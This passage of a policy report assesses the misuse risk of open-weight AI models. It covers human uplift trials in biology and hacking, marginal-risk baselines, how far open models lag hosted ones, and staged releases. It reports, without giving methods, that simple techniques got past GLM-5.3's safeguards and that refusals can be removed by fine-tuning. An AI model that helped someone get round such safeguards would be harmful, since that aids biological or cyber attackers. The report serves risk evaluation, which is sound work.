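Lack of knowledge in the models is a less convincing explanation, because Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 60% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, about twice the experts' score. High test scores evidently did not lead to good plans from these novices, which is also a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's automated tests of fine-tuned gpt-oss.

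### How much open models have changed

The Llama results are out of date. All 13 open models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, scoring from 48% to 61%. Llama 2 has no score on that test, but participants who used it struggled with invented references and basic errors, and the researchers thought a future model might be far more capable.

Open-weight models' progress is easier to see in hacking. When Wan and colleagues let Llama 3 405B attack a computer by itself in 2024, every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a recent hosted model on three of AISI's simulated networks. Meta's trial cannot set an upper limit on the uplift from such a model, because it is far stronger than the one Meta tested and no longer needs a person to copy its commands into a terminal.

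### The trial nobody has published

| Trial | Model | Participants | Internet-only comparison | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Llama 2 | 17 people | No | In one of two versions |
| Wan and colleagues | Llama 3 | 62 people | Yes, always before using the model | Unclear |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Llama 3 | Pairs, number unpublished | Yes, separate group | Not stated |
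| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Beam and Kimi K3 | 20 people | No | Not stated |

As of early December 2026, no human trial published in academic papers or in the public reports of Western and Chinese developers and government institutes appears to have combined a current open-weight model, fine-tuning and a control arm. Companies and governments may have run unpublished trials. AISI's and NIST's hacking tests of Chinese open models did not measure how much the models helped people.

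None of the four trials let participants train or adapt a model. The researchers or developers set up the models, and participants used them much as they would use a hosted service. The trials therefore didn't test most of what people can do when they have a model's weights. Only the hackathon included a version that someone had altered after release.

A better trial could randomly assign people to the internet alone, an ordinary open-weight model or a fine-tuned version of it, and give both model groups the same tools. Researchers could keep the fine-tuned model on their own secure servers to avoid releasing a more dangerous version. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 would cost more than the $220 spent on Llama 2 because it has about 40 times as many parameters, but recruiting enough people would probably still be harder.

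## What the comparison is with, and how long a finding lasts

An internet-only control arm shows how much a model adds beyond what a search engine provides. A developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs to know the release's marginal risk, which is how much it adds beyond the models people can already get. That risk can shrink as soon as another company publishes a similar model, even though the first model has not changed.

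*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* divides the assessment of marginal risk into six steps. Assessors name a specific threat, estimate the risk it would pose without open models, and examine existing defences. They then look for evidence of the risk open models add, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. An uplift trial helps with only two of these steps. Its control arm shows what people can already do, and the difference between the arms shows what the model adds. Trials usually leave out defences such as the screening of DNA orders, so the real increase in danger may be smaller than a large uplift in a trial suggests.

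### One release, several baselines

In the earlier invented example, 5% of people succeeded with the internet alone, 9% with an open model that no longer refused, and 15% with a stronger hosted model that never refused. Suppose a developer now publishes another open model, and 12% succeed with it once someone has removed its refusals.

| Baseline | Success rate with the baseline | What the new model adds, in points |
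|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 5% | 7 |
| Hosted model whose refusals stop four people in five | 7% | 5 |
| Existing open model, refusals removed | 9% | 3 |
| Hosted model whose refusals everyone can evade | 15% | Nothing |

People choose the best option they have. If a fifth of them can get past the hosted model's refusals, that fifth gains nothing from the release. The other four fifths would otherwise use the existing open model, so they gain three points. The average gain is therefore 2.4 points, whereas a trial with an internet-only control arm would measure seven.

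The hosted baseline is the hardest to set, because it depends on how easily people can evade a provider's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). In their simulations, simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, and a more determined attacker might do better against Claude. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that anyone can misuse the strongest hosted models.

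Other hosted models are much more permissive. Google's Gemini 2.5 models answered most of BioTIER's dangerous questions without any tricks. A developer who cites hosted models as the baseline should therefore name one that people can use for the harmful task. Even then, the provider may block that use next month, while the open model will stay available.

Releasing a model's weights also changes the baseline for other companies' models. SecureBio points out that even the most robust safeguards on hosted models offer little practical security if people can freely download a capable, permissive model. A release can therefore make other companies' refusals less protective, and comparing two models' test scores doesn't measure this effect.

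### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology, the company's threshold for meaningful help to novices. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI concluded from its tests that the answer to both questions was no.

The second answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the assessment, and OpenAI found them capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The research organisation Epoch AI dates the release of Qwen 3 Thinking to 25 July 2025, 11 days before gpt-oss. An assessment completed a month earlier might have found a larger marginal risk in the same model.

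OpenAI also found that no single open model was consistently the best at biology, and that gpt-oss led on some tests. People can use a different model for each part of a project. So a model that only matches its rivals on average may still provide uplift if it leads on the part where people usually get stuck.

### Many small steps

Judging each release against the last one has an obvious danger. Suppose that every new open model raises people's success rate by a fifth over the model before it, starting from 5%. The first release raises the rate to 6%, which looks harmless. After ten releases, it is:

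5% × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 31%

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai. They warn that increases that each look acceptable can compound into a substantial one.

This is the "boiling frog" problem that a practitioner described to Paskov and colleagues. Trials that compare each model only with its predecessor would probably miss it, because detecting the step from 5% to 6% takes about 8,100 people per arm by the usual approximation, more than a trial of ordinary size would have. Comparing the tenth model with the internet alone would take only about 30 people per arm. This is a good reason to keep an internet-only arm even after it no longer reflects what people use.

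A defender of the marginal approach can reply that each developer controls only its own releases. If ten equally capable models are already public, withholding an eleventh makes nobody safer, however large the total risk has become. On this view, the accumulated risk is a reason to limit all developers, and the marginal comparison is still the right way to judge a single release.

The reply works for a model that adds nothing, but less well for one that adds a little, because that model becomes part of the baseline for the next release. Using a fixed limit alongside the marginal test mostly solves this problem, and OpenAI's threshold for High capability was such a limit. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending any release that crosses a preset red line, regardless of what rivals have published, and periodically reviewing whether the threshold for release should change.

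Another of their recommendations is less convincing. They would base the scrutiny a release gets on how capable the model is relative to the best hosted models, with only light measures for models well below them. But if the hosted models' safeguards work, those models are hard to misuse, and a much less capable open model may still be the most dangerous one available.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

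In mid-2026, SecureBio said open models were around four months behind hosted ones. This is probably not a separate measurement of biology, since Marshall and colleagues cite the same figure from Epoch AI. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a general capability index, and found that the best open models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Four months may underestimate the lag between hosted and open models. According to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a science newsletter, Epoch re-estimates the scores many times from resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these estimates. This lenient test can make the lag look shorter. The comparison also leaves out some of the strongest hosted models, which companies hold back.

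Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives a more recent estimate based on a different general index. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available hosted model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, it was still the best open model and was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

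The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applied Epoch's method to hacking and related skills, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Fasano and colleagues imply a slightly shorter gap. They found that GLM-5.3 had strong exploit-building abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

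The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because some developers train on material resembling the public tests, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

| Estimate | What it compares | How far open models trail |
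|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public and private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months (public), 8 to 10 (private) |

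Three to seven months is a reasonable summary of how far open models lag in late 2026. AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity has probably narrowed. But a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In NIST's test on a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

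None of these estimates measures the gap in biology, and a general index may not predict it well. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Kimi K3 and the older Kimi K2.6 both scored 50.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in virology experiments. In April 2026, the month Kimi K2.6 came out, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%. If both teams ran the same version of the test, the best open and hosted models scored almost the same.

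### When open models caught up with the Active Site trial

Because open models trail hosted ones, a trial of today's hosted models can show what open models will do for people several months from now. This works only if the trial turns the safeguards off and gives participants the tools that later users will have. The amount of notice also depends on how quickly the researchers publish:

notice = lag of open models − time from the hosted model's release to the trial's results

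The Active Site trial ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, can represent the hosted models of that period.

| Date | Event | Score on Epoch AI's general index |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 released | 147.3 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 released, midway through the trial | 150.0 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 weights published | 146.5 |
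| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 weights published | 148.2 |
| February 2026 | Trial results published | |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 weights published | 151.6 |

Open models had roughly caught up with o3 in general ability before the results appeared. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than o3 about nine and a half months after o3's release, though the margins of error overlap so much that open models may have caught up earlier or later than that. Participants also used GPT-5, whose score Kimi K2.5 had not reached.

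The date is less clear for biology. In August 2025, o3 still scored highest on the virology and ProtocolQA tests in OpenAI's comparison, ahead of three rival open models and the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 50.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well above o3's 43.8% on the original version. If the two versions are comparable, an open model overtook o3 on that test between August 2025 and 20 April 2026. Public scores do not show whether this happened before the trial's results.

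Either way, the trial gave little notice before open models caught up. Its results came about ten months after o3's release, roughly as long as open models took to catch up on the general index. A faster team might start as soon as a model is released, spend two months in the laboratory and publish two months later. Its results would give three months' notice if open models lagged by seven months, but none if they lagged by four.

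A null result is also likely to go out of date sooner than a positive one. The upper bound from the Active Site trial was already nearly out of date when the results came out, because open models were reaching or approaching the level of the models it had tested. A finding of large uplift would have stayed relevant, because better models would probably help at least as much. Even so, a later release might have a low marginal risk if similar models were already public.

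### Evidence for a release that nobody can reverse

AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they cannot run a long trial before each release. METR's proposal for trials about twice a year relies on companies tightening the safeguards on models already in use if a trial reveals a problem.

METR therefore excludes releases that nobody can roll back, and cases where the danger between trials would be intolerable or the wait for the next trial would be too long. The first exclusion always applies to an open-weight release. A hosted provider also cannot take back help its model has already given, but it can stop providing more.

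Some invented figures show how much this changes the evidence a developer needs. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model gives dangerous uplift. If it hosts the model and a trial settles the matter after six months, the expected period of danger is:

0.1 × 6 = 0.6 months

If the developer publishes the weights instead, and no equally capable open model would have appeared for three years, the expected period is 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 months. To reduce this to 0.6 months, the developer would have to put the chance of dangerous uplift below 1.7%. The comparison favors the open release, because it assumes that the hosted model's safeguards do nothing until the trial ends.

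The result changes if another company is about to publish an equally capable model anyway. If the developer is three months ahead, its release brings the danger forward by only three months, and the expected period is 0.3 months. A developer whose model is well ahead of other open models therefore needs much stronger evidence than one whose model matches them. But relying on a rival's plans is risky, since the rival may be waiting to see what the developer does.

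Before a leading developer publishes weights, it has to finish a trial on a version of the model that has no refusals, good tools and whatever capability fine-tuning a serious adversary could afford. The trial needs enough participants to rule out the level of uplift the developer considers unacceptable. The developer should also decide in advance which result would stop the release, and leave a margin for improvements that others will make later.

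Few developers could run such a trial for every model, so they may hope to rely on trials of stronger hosted models. At the current lag between hosted and open models, METR's schedule would leave gaps. Suppose researchers test new hosted models every six months and publish four months after those models come out. The results would always cover the latest open models only if the lag were at least 6 + 4 = 10 months. With a lag of seven months, each trial would provide a valid upper bound for three months, followed by three months without one.

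One solution is a staged release, in which the developer first hosts the model, while it can still change the safeguards, and publishes the weights after a trial. Tse and colleagues describe a version of this for GLM-5.3. Z.ai first gave vetted security partners controlled access, then opened the model to more users through an API, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Later findings by Fasano and colleagues show the limits of this approach. A delay gives people time to test and prepare, but it makes the published model safer only if the developer acts on the test results.

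### What delay costs

Waiting for a trial could easily delay a release by half a year, and many people have legitimate uses for the weights in the meantime. Some research on how models work internally requires access to their parameters, which an ordinary API does not provide. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run an open model on their own premises, and users can rely on a version that no provider will withdraw.

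Defenders also benefit from open models. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can adapt them and run them on their own systems to look for flaws or respond to an attack. Open models can also cost less, which matters to teams with small budgets. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.6 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For another such pair, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28.

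Some defensive work can begin before a model's weights are published. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted organisations to which Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Early access favours defenders whom a company already knows and trusts, so a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have to wait. The head start is more useful in cybersecurity, where a programmer can sometimes fix a flaw in days, than in biology, where better screening or new vaccines take much longer.

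The benefits of a release, like its risks, depend on which models are already available. If similar open models exist, researchers and defenders can use those while they wait, so a delay does them little harm. A developer can't consistently argue both that its model adds almost no risk because equivalents are available and that withholding it for six months would greatly harm research. Exceptions include organisations that won't use Chinese models and have to rely on American ones, which by Raschka's measure are about three months further behind. For them, a delayed American release could be a real loss even if the model would add little to what attackers can already download.
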